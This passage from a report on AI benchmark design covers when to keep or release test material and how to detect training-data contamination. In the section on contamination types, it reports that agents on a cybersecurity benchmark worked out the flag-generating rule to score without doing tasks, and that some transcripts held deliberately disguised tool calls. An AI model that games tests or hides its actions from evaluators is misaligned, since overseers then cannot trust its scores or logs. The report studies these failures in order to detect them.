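Cruz and Aji want to release all the tasks, the scoring code and the harness after each event. They would judge a pilot partly by whether at least one independent group could reproduce some of the results or run the harness on a new model. The organisers would keep a small bank of unused items but would otherwise need new tasks for each event.

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's questions, answers and scoring rules private, but publishing what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. Their model is the SAT, a US college admission test whose publisher keeps live questions secret but releases the test's specifications and studies of how well it predicts college grades. Truong and colleagues think AI tests need stricter secrecy than the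 SAT, because people remember little of an exam, whereas a company can store every question that reaches its servers.

They also draw on economic theory. If an evaluator announces that it will put most of the weight on either mazes or trading games, without saying which, a developer who wants a safe result has to work on both. In one model they cite, this uncertainty can work better than any openly announced weighting if the developer dislikes risk and knows its own strengths better than the evaluator does. That is a reason to hide content before a test, but not to keep it hidden afterwards if the next test uses new content.

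Truong and colleagues also don't make clear whether the scoring rules would be public. They define the rules as content, which should be private, but elsewhere include scoring criteria in the design, which should be public. This matters a great deal for inspection, because most of the faults OpenAI's audits found were in the tests that decide the score. A public design also wouldn't have exposed the errors in FrontierMath, because they were in individual problems.

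The US standards agency NIST goes further in its tests of face recognition software, keeping its test images from the companies that take part, often even after an evaluation has ended, according to Truong and colleagues. It publishes its procedures and detailed reports, which include error rates and differences between demographic groups. Because the images stay secret, NIST can reuse them to compare this year's software with last year's. The companies have to trust NIST, which is easier because it is a government body that sells no face recognition software. They learn how often their software fails but can't look at the faces it confused. They can make up for some of this by studying other photographs, as ARC-AGI's competitors did with public puzzles, but developers tested on a world with a unique hidden rule would have no such substitute.

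A private company may find it harder to earn the same trust. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) describe a language test from RWS TrainAI that keeps its items private and publishes only examples that aren't in use. Linguists wrote sentences in 30 languages, checked each other's work and selected the sentences that were hardest for current models to judge as grammatical or not. This selection also favours sentences with wrong labels, for the same reason that faulty problems collected among o3's failures. The linguists' checks should have removed many of these, but a developer whose model gives a different answer from the label can't examine the label.

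*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes that evaluators routinely publish each test item with the exact input, the model's response and its score, whenever that is legal and ethical. The paper's archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Evaluators already produce this data, so publishing it requires conversion and checking but no new runs. To limit contamination, the paper suggests holding back some items, giving others only to registered researchers, or releasing them after a fixed delay. It acknowledges that nobody has yet shown how well these safeguards work.

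| Position | What opens after the test | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Cruz and Aji | Tasks, scoring code and harness | A small bank of unused items, and logs that a private service won't release |
| Truong and colleagues | The purpose of the test and evidence of its validity | Questions and answers |
| NIST's face recognition tests | Procedures, error rates and analysis | The images |
| *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* | Items, inputs, responses and scores, possibly after a delay | Items held back for later tests, and material under legal limits |

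These positions are closer than they seem. Truong and colleagues recommend replacing hidden questions regularly, because even secret ones leak through repeated use. Once an evaluator has permanently replaced a question, keeping the old one secret protects very little, and publishing it lets developers study how their models failed on it. Permanent secrecy makes the most sense for material that can't be replaced, or that the evaluator needs for comparisons over many years.

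### When an enclave hides the test from its developer

In the double-blind test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor its model's responses. This protected the prompts for later use, but it also prevented the inspection that Xu and Ren require. A developer in this position may learn what share of the prompts its model answered harmfully, but not which ones or why.

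An enclave can hide a test during the run and still allow inspection later. Because its memory is lost at shutdown, the two sides have to arrange beforehand to save an encrypted record and decide who will hold the key. An evaluator with the only key could refuse to open a record that showed its test to be faulty. Giving an independent auditor a copy of the key prevents this. The record may also contain the developer's secrets, such as parts of the harness, so both sides should list in advance what each may withhold.

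They then have several ways to open the record.

| Way of opening the record | What the developer learns | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator releases everything later | Why its system failed in each world | The evaluator needs new worlds for the next test |
| An independent auditor reads everything | Whether the test was fair, and whatever the auditor reports about the failures | The developer can't follow up its own ideas |
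| The developer's staff read the record under supervision, without copying it | Much of what a full release would tell them | They remember what they read |
| The evaluator releases a random sample | Why its system failed in the sampled worlds | Rare faults and failures may not be in the sample |

Releasing the data later is the only option that fully meets Xu and Ren's requirement. This has little downside when the test worlds come from a generator, because the evaluator can generate new ones.

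Releasing the generator as well would let developers practise on as many worlds as they like. But without it, they can't carry out step 2 of the inspection, which confirms that the seed produces the released world. The evaluator can instead give developers the finished world, with its rules and scoring code, and let an auditor run the secret generator on the seed. This requires a separate commitment for the generator and for each world, so that the evaluator can open one without the others. If the evaluator derived all the seeds from one secret number, it must not release that number while some of the worlds are still in use.

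An auditor is well placed to find faulty tests but less useful for improving the system, because the developer's engineers know what they changed last month and which explanations they have already ruled out. The engineers can ask the auditor questions, such as whether the system lost track of its position, but only questions they have thought of.

Supervised viewing protects long lists of questions better than it protects hidden rules. Nobody will remember 500 mathematics problems after reading them for an afternoon, but an engineer can easily remember that red doors open only after the player has touched a blue wall. If the next test uses that rule, the engineer's employer has an advantage, even without notes.

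As in TRUCE's audits, a small random sample is enough to catch a widespread fault, provided the people who examine it recognise the fault. Those who examined Epoch's early sample seem to have missed it. The evaluator shouldn't choose the sample itself, since it could leave out worlds it knows are faulty. It can instead select the sample after the test by a public random draw, the method it used to select the worlds.

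Developers would rather see the worlds in which their systems failed than a random selection, but opening only those would distort the next test. Suppose a system fails in 40 of 100 worlds, and the evaluator opens those 40 and reuses the other 60. The same system would then score close to 100% without having improved.

The evaluator should retire a world as soon as developers see it, however they see it. It can keep using a world after an auditor reads the record, provided the auditor has no ties to any developer and reports nothing that gives away the world's rules. For a small library of hand-built worlds, a reasonable compromise is to have an auditor read the whole record, and to open a random share of the worlds to developers and retire them after each round. If the worlds are generated, the evaluator can open and retire every world it has used.

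### Dangerous and personal material

Xu and Ren want developers to be able to inspect all the data, but some of it would be irresponsible to make public. The prompts in the Gemini test covered biological weapons and cyberattacks, and a model's harmful answers could be more dangerous than the prompts. For tests that reveal security weaknesses, Cruz and Aji suggest delaying the release, removing the working details of an attack, or first warning those who can fix them.

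The developer may still need to see such material to fix the tested model. The evaluator can therefore give the developer more than it gives the public, with conditions on storage and use. The evaluator should then assume the developer knows those prompts and not use them to test the developer's next model.

Personal data sets a similar limit. Truong and colleagues note that Stanford normally publishes everything from HELM, its collection of tests, but withholds some medical items to protect patients. Delaying release doesn't help, because a patient's records are just as private a year later. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* points out that asking researchers to register doesn't override the law or a licence either. Cruz and Aji would avoid tasks that need personal data, which is easy in an artificial world but often impossible when an agent works with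 real email accounts or customers.

If an evaluator removes text from a record, it should mark the gap, give the reason and publish a commitment to the missing text. An auditor who is allowed to see the original can then check it against the commitment. If the missing text is easy to guess, like a phone number, the evaluator has to hash it together with a long random value, as with a short seed, but in this case it should never publish that value.

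## Checking whether later tests are contaminated

Opening a record lets developers learn from it, but it also lets the test material spread. Cruz and Aji point out that tasks from past competitions can end up in training data once the organisers release them. This can happen without the developer's knowledge, because many companies train models on text scraped from the web. An evaluator planning another test has to work out which tests the opened material could contaminate, and then check whether it has.

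### What the opened material can spoil

Suppose an evaluator lets a developer inspect the record of a maze test. The developer may learn where the exit of maze 17 is, that the generator always puts the exit in a corner, or just that the evaluator tests systems on mazes. Each piece of knowledge undermines a different claim about a later test.

| What the developer or system knows | What a later test can no longer show | What it can still show |
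|---|---|---|
| One opened instance | That the system can solve that instance unaided | That it can solve new instances, if they differ enough from the opened one |
| The generator | That the system can handle an unfamiliar family of worlds | That it can learn the details of a new instance in a familiar family |
| The general kind of test | That the system can cope with a format and goal nobody prepared it for | That it can discover new rules within a known format |

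A test run in July 2026 shows how much damage knowledge of a generator can do. OpenAI was testing agents on a cybersecurity benchmark in which the answer to each task is a secret string called a flag. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) reports that within hours the agents worked out the rule that generates the flags. They could then produce the flag for any task without doing the task. OpenAI says that anyone can recover this rule from the benchmark's published code. It is not known whether this affected any reported score, since most runs ended before the agents had settled on an approach. An evaluator who wants to release a generator can prevent this problem by generating each answer from a secret random number instead of a rule in the code.

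### Five types of contamination

Angulo and colleagues sort contamination by the safeguard that it defeats. The examples in the table apply their five types to test worlds.

| Type | What reaches the system | Safeguard that fails to stop it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, even if somebody has reworded or translated it | None, since keeping the item secret would have stopped it | An opened world enters the training data |
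| Derivative | The source from which somebody wrote the item | Keeping the item secret | A designer bases a secret game on a little-known published one |
| Temporal | An outcome that became known after somebody wrote the item | Checking the item's sources | A world replays last year's market prices, and the system's training data includes them |
| Distributional | The pattern that many items share | Writing new items after the system's training | The system has practised on thousands of worlds from the same generator |
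| Acquired | The answer, while the test is running | Every safeguard on training data | An agent finds the solution in a file in its own environment |

They conclude that a private test set stops only direct contamination. This is a fair warning about tests in medicine or law, where the correct answers usually rest on published evidence. Secrecy protects an artificial world better, because its rules are invented and there are few outside sources and no real outcomes for a system to learn. The main remaining dangers are that the system has practiced on similar worlds or finds answers during the run.

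One remedy for distributional contamination is to publish the generator so that anyone can produce new test items, but this also lets developers practise on it. Another remedy avoids this problem by having the evaluator decide in advance on changes that shouldn't matter to a capable system, such as new names or numbers, and report the scores with and without them.

Acquired contamination depends on what a system does in a particular run, so nobody can certify in advance that a test is free of it. The evaluator has to read the transcripts of each run, but these can be misleading. Independent investigators estimated that over 7% of the transcripts from the July 2026 runs contained tool calls that the agents had deliberately disguised. The evaluator therefore also needs network and system logs that the agent can't reach.

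Angulo and colleagues argue that checks after the fact can reveal contamination but can't prove there is none. To find any of the first four types, an evaluator needs either the training data, which is unavailable for closed models, or an assumption about how models memorise, which may be false. Acquired contamination is easier to check for, because the evaluator already has the transcripts and can collect the other logs itself.

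### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to search the training data for long runs of words that also occur in the test. For a closed model, only the developer can do this, so everybody else has to trust the result.

The search can raise false alarms. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of SQuAD, a reading test built on Wikipedia passages. Any training set that includes Wikipedia will overlap with SQuAD, even if the training set contains none of the questions. The search can also miss real contamination. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with 13 billion parameters reached GPT-4's level on a benchmark after training on reworded versions of the benchmark's items. A search for matching words doesn't catch such rewording.

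Worlds are even harder to find this way, because a maze and its mirror image may share no lines of text. A developer searching for opened worlds should compare layouts and rules as well as wording.

A canary string makes the search easier. It is a long random sequence of characters that the evaluator puts in every file of the test. Developers can use it to filter those files out of their training data. Anyone can also give a model the first half of the string and ask for the rest. If the missing half has 16 characters, each with 16 possible values, the chance of guessing it is about 1 in 18 billion billion, so a model that completes the string has almost certainly been exposed to it.

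A model that can reproduce a canary string may have seen it on a web page about canary strings rather than in the test. Failure to reproduce the string is even weaker evidence that the model hasn't seen the test, since somebody may have copied the test without the string, or the model may have read the string too rarely to memorise it. Using a different string in each file helps to identify which file leaked. Angulo and colleagues also suggest hiding canaries in the answer key, where they would expose an agent that retrieves the key during a run.

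### Looking for traces in the model's probabilities

An evaluator who doesn't have the training data can look for traces of the test in the model itself. A language model assigns a probability to any text, and training on a text tends to raise that probability. Membership inference uses this and similar signals to guess whether a text was in the training data. Most versions need the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide in full.

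Researchers evaluate such a detector on pairs of items, one that the model has trained on and one that it hasn't. The detector's score, called AUROC, is how often it ranks the trained-on item higher, so guessing would score 50%.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tried ten detectors on deliberately contaminated models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on ordinary material plus half the questions and worked answers from six mathematics and science benchmarks. At first, the better detectors worked fairly well. Three that use only the model's own probabilities scored around 73%, and one that also assumes access to the distribution of the training data scored 89%.

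They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on other questions, a usual step in making a reasoning model. The detectors generally became less accurate, but the model kept much of its unfair advantage. The table shows its average score on the six benchmarks.

| Training with worked answers | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning on clean questions |
|---|---|---|
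| Included half the test questions | 47.2% | 45.6% |
| Included no test questions | 38.4% | 40.5% |
| Advantage from contamination | 8.8 points | 5.0 points |

Detection kept getting worse as Wang and colleagues continued the reinforcement learning. Their longest run had only 156 steps, far fewer than some advanced open models receive. They trace the effect to a mechanism, used in many reinforcement-learning methods, that reweights each update and limits its size. A simpler method without this mechanism left the trained and untrained questions as easy to tell apart as before, and adding the mechanism made detection harder.

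A developer could also hide contamination by training on the test questions last. When Wang and colleagues trained finished reasoning models on test questions with worked reasoning, nearly all the detectors did little better than guessing. The training also made the models more confident on similar questions it hadn't included, so confidence no longer showed which questions the models had been trained on.

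A system may also be trained on test material during reinforcement learning, for example by practising in an opened world. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that existing detectors perform close to random guessing on this kind of contamination. It proposes a method called Self-Critique, which improves the detection score by up to 30%.

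Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, detect contamination by comparing a model's internal activity layer by layer. They find, for instance, that contaminated models react more strongly to small changes in the input. Their method outperformed detectors that rely on the model's output. To use it, an outsider would need the model's weights or an enclave that runs the analysis.

Both new methods look promising, but the evidence for each comes from the team that invented it. The older detectors are of little use for showing that a current reasoning model is uncontaminated, since Wang and colleagues' contaminated models would often have passed them.

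### Checking whether a model prefers the published order

Oren and colleagues designed a test with a known false alarm rate. If a benchmark's items are in random order, a model that has never seen the list should have no tendency to assign that order a higher probability than any other, but a model that has memorised the published file may assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one.

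1. The evaluator joins the items in their published order and asks the model for the probability of the whole text.
2. The evaluator shuffles the items m times and gets the probability of each shuffled version.
3. The evaluator counts the shuffled versions that the model finds more likely than the published one. Call this number b.

The p-value is the chance that a model that has never seen the list would favour the published order at least this strongly:

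p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

If the published order beats all 99 shuffled ones, p is 1/100. If 24 shuffled orders beat it, p is 25/100, which is no evidence of contamination.

This version needs an enormous number of shuffles to produce very small p-values, so Oren and colleagues also divide the list into blocks and compare the published order within each block with the average of its shuffled orders. They then use a standard statistical test to check whether the published order has a consistent advantage across the blocks.

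To find out how well this works, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a mixture of Wikipedia text and ten test sets. The test detected all seven sets that occurred at least ten times in the training data, but none of the three that occurred once. In another experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies. So the test could easily miss a record that a developer's training data contains only once.

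Oren and colleagues found little evidence of contamination in four public models. The lowest p-value for a single benchmark was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions. Since they ran 28 tests, there was about a 3% chance of at least one result that low even without contamination. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same method to other benchmarks and open models with about seven billion parameters. With a threshold of 0.001, it flagged every model except the base version of Gemma.

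Both findings may be right, since the studies used different benchmarks, but some of the second study's positive results could be false. The test is valid only if the original order was random. If questions about the same passage are listed together, for example, even a model that has never seen the list may assign that order a higher probability. Oren and colleagues set aside 14 parts of one benchmark because the test flagged them in models known not to have trained on it.

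An evaluator can prepare for this test by shuffling a long list of worlds before publishing it. But the test detects only verbatim copying, so it will miss a system that learned the worlds by playing them, or one whose developer reshuffled the list. It also requires access to the model's probabilities.

### Planting arbitrary answers

An evaluator can get stronger evidence by planting answers that a system could know only from the opened material. *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for question sets, and is named after the dye packs that banks hide among banknotes to mark stolen money.

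1. Before releasing the test, the evaluator chooses several harmless phrases, such as a remark about trusting one's intuition.
2. For each phrase, the evaluator draws one of the answer options at random.
3. The evaluator adds the phrase to a group of questions and marks the drawn option as correct on all of them, whether or not it is.
4. Later, the evaluator gives these questions to a model and notes which option it chooses most often for each phrase.
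5. The evaluator counts the phrases for which this option matches the planted one.

A model that hasn't seen the planted answers matches each with a chance of 1/K, where K is the number of options. This holds even if the model has a habit of choosing the first option, because the draw was random. With B phrases, the chance of at least t matches is

P(X ≥ t) = Σ<sub>i=t</sub><sup>B</sup> C(B, i) (1/K)<sup>i</sup> (1 − 1/K)<sup>B−i</sup>

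where C(B, i) is the number of ways to choose i phrases from B. With ten options and eight phrases, the chance of seven or more matches is about 7 in 10 million. With a single phrase it would be 1 in 10, far too high to justify an accusation.

Cheng and colleagues tried this on five open models with seven or eight billion parameters, replacing a tenth of the questions in each benchmark. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, models trained once on the released file matched at least seven of the eight planted answers, while clean models matched at most one. The method was less reliable with open-ended questions, where one contaminated model matched only four of eight, though the chance of a clean model matching at least four is about 0.5%.

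The evaluator needs only the model's answers, so the method works on commercial services. But a developer can spot the planted questions and remove them, and further training may weaken the effect. Cheng and colleagues guarantee a low rate of false alarms, but they don't guarantee that the method will catch every contaminated model. The method also doesn't work on material that is already public, because the evaluator has to plant the answers before release.

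In a test world, the evaluator can plant answers without marking anything falsely. Suppose a world contains 40 places where the system must choose one of eight doors. At each place, the evaluator has hidden a prize behind a door picked at random, and nothing in the world hints at which door it is. The evaluator counts only the first door the system opens at each place. A system that knows nothing about the prizes' positions should find 5 of the 40 on average.

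Now suppose that a system finds 12. The chance of finding at least that many by luck is

P(X ≥ 12) = Σ<sub>k=12</sub><sup>40</sup> C(40, k) (1/8)<sup>k</sup> (7/8)<sup>40−k</sup> ≈ 0.0027

or about 1 in 364. That is strong evidence if the evaluator tested one system. If the evaluator tested 50 clean systems, there would be a 13% chance that at least one of them found 12 or more. Requiring 14 correct choices brings this down to about 1%.

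A stricter threshold misses more contaminated systems. A system that remembered the prizes at 4 of the 40 places would find 8.5 on average, so it would usually fall below even the lower threshold.

If the evaluator had already released the world's record, a positive result shows that the system has picked up that record, which its developer was entitled to read. If the world was still sealed, a positive result points to a leak or to an agent that found the answers during the run. The evaluator should leave the door choices out of the main score, because they measure only luck or prior knowledge.

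### Comparing opened worlds with fresh ones

The other methods look for signs of exposure. Comparing scores on opened and fresh material shows whether exposure has actually helped.

The classic example is GSM1k, a set of 1,205 school mathematics problems written by people as a new equivalent of the public benchmark GSM8k. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* and took care to match the difficulty of the two sets. When they showed people four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. People given 15 minutes solved about the same number of problems from each set. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which the team regarded as uncontaminated because of their age, also did about equally well on both.

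Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, with consistent drops in the Phi and Mistral families. (Cruz and Aji quote 13% for the same study, but its version with results up to July 2024 gives 8%.) The leading models showed little or no drop. Models with larger drops tended to assign higher probabilities to the old problems, which suggests they had partly memorised those problems.

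Phi-2's score dropped 6 points on the new problems, but it still solved over half of them, so a drop doesn't mean that a model can only recite memorized answers. A model may also have seen the old problems even if its score doesn't drop. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that the strongest models had learned to solve such problems anyway than that their developers had kept their training data unusually clean.

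The team kept GSM1k private but promised to release it by June 2025, or earlier if three open models from different families reached 95%. Testing commercial models still meant sending them the problems, so the team held back a few extra ones in case the rest leaked. Later in 2024, other researchers tested models on word problems with changed names or numbers, or with irrelevant details added. According to a summary by Angulo and colleagues, models with high scores often failed on these altered problems. New problems written to an old template may therefore fail to reveal that a model depends on that template.

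Comparing results by date takes less work. In *SGAnalog*, Li and Ding (2026) asked models to turn drawings of electronic circuits into exact written descriptions. They divided the 66 circuits by whether the published version of each came out after the model's training data ended.

| Model | Newer circuits | Score on newer circuits | Score on older circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13 | 30.8% | 62.3% |
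| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13 | 30.8% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 36 | 38.9% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5 | 38 | 15.8% | 10.7% |

Claude Fable 5's drop of more than 30 points on the 13 newest circuits suggests contamination, but those circuits may also be harder. Li and Ding warn against treating these differences as estimates of contamination, partly because earlier versions of the newer circuits may also have been public. Gemini's results could help to distinguish the two explanations, because its training data ends a year before those 13 circuits. If Gemini also did much worse on them than on the other 23 circuits that were new to it, difficulty would be the more likely explanation.

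Gemini would then serve as a reference system, one that can't have seen any of the material. An evaluator can prepare a better reference by freezing a system before opening the worlds. In the following example, the evaluator opens 100 worlds and later runs two systems on those and on 100 fresh ones.

| | Opened worlds solved | Fresh worlds solved | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
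| System under test | 70 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 15 points | 6.8 points |
| Reference, frozen before the opening | 50 of 100 | 46 of 100 | 4 points | 7.1 points |
| Difference between the gaps | | | 11 points | 9.8 points |

Each standard error is the square root of the sum of the two scores' variances. For the system under test, this is √(0.70 × 0.30/100 + 0.55 × 0.45/100), or 0.068. Taken alone, the 15-point gap is more than twice its standard error and looks like contamination.

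But the reference also did slightly better in the opened worlds, which it can't have seen, so they may be a little easier. Subtracting the reference's gap leaves 11 points, with a standard error of 9.8. The 95% confidence interval is about −8 to 30 points, so the result is compatible with anything from no contamination to a lot.

The evaluator can reduce the uncertainty by comparing the two systems world by world, since worlds that are hard for one are often hard for the other. If their results had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would fall to about 7 points, still too large to settle the question. The reference system should also be about as capable as the system under test. A system that solves only 2% of the opened worlds can't do much worse in harder ones, so its score would show little about their difficulty.

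Planning the comparison before opening any worlds is better. The evaluator can make 200 worlds at once, choose 100 at random to open and keep the rest sealed. Any difference in difficulty between the two sets is then due to chance. The standard error of the plain gap already covers that difference, so the evaluator doesn't need the reference to correct for it.

None of these comparisons shows whether a system benefits from knowledge of the generator, because that knowledge would raise its score in both opened and fresh worlds. To check for it, the evaluator needs worlds with rules the generator can't produce.

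### Facts that the system was not shown

Sometimes a system reveals contamination by using a fact that it couldn't have learned from the test. The ARC Prize Foundation reported that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC-AGI's code for matching numbers to colours, although the prompt contained only numbers. Such evidence can be strong. For example, a model that guessed three different colours from ten would match them to the right three numbers once in 720 attempts, on average.

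However, the colour code is the same in all ARC-AGI puzzles, including the public ones. A model's use of it is therefore good evidence that the model knew the kind of test, but not that it had seen a private puzzle. An evaluator who wants to detect knowledge of a particular world needs a fact unique to that world.

Li and Ding build such a check into their circuit benchmark. They offer a version of each drawing with the designer's names for the parts and connections removed. If a model reproduces one of the missing names, it has either memorised the original or looked it up. The name has to be unusual, since any model might guess "input". Li and Ding propose this check but report no case of a model reproducing a missing name.

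A lower score without the names is much weaker evidence. Claude Opus 5 got 51.5% of the circuits exactly right with names and 36.4% without them. Li and Ding think the names may have helped it follow the lines in the drawing.

To check whether a system is using facts it hasn't observed, the evaluator needs to see its reasoning or at least its actions. For example, an agent in a maze might walk straight to a hidden switch before seeing any clue to where it is. The evaluator should decide which facts count before reading the transcripts, because anyone who reads thousands of pages will find some lucky guesses.

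### What to do with the result

When a check suggests contamination, the evaluator should first look for an innocent explanation, such as a list that wasn't in random order or a fact that was easy to guess. A second method that relies on different evidence is useful here. If the result holds up, the evaluator should identify what the system knew and withdraw only the claims that depended on the system not knowing it.

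If the contamination is limited to an opened instance, retesting the system in fresh worlds is enough. If it extends to the generator, the evaluator needs either new rules or a narrower claim that covers only worlds of a familiar kind. If a sealed world has leaked, the evaluator should also retire every other world that was stored with it or handled by the same people. None of these results proves that the developer cheated, since the developer may have picked up the material in a routine collection of web pages.

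After a negative result, the evaluator should report which methods it used and how large an effect they could have missed. For instance, the comparison with the reference system would reliably detect only differences of about 27 points or more. Calling a system "uncontaminated" on that basis would be misleading, and the next test still needs fresh worlds.

If the result is unclear, the evaluator needs more data or a more modest claim. The evaluator would need about 620 opened worlds and 620 fresh ones to detect a true difference of 11 points four times out of five. A generator can supply that many worlds cheaply if the evaluator has opened enough of them, but a studio can't. The evaluator should fix the number in advance, because adding worlds until the result looks significant makes a false alarm more likely.

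If more data isn't available, the evaluator should say so when reporting the score. Angulo and colleagues propose a form that lets evaluators enter "unknown" for each type of contamination and give the reason, which may be that nobody could check, nobody did check, or the information is confidential. In their audit of 38 documents about AI evaluations, only 5% fully described their controls against direct contamination, and none covered all five types.

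The evaluator in the illustration can still publish the system's 55% score in the fresh worlds. If those worlds stayed secret, the system can't have trained on them, so whatever caused the gap, the score is fair evidence of how the system handles new worlds from that generator.
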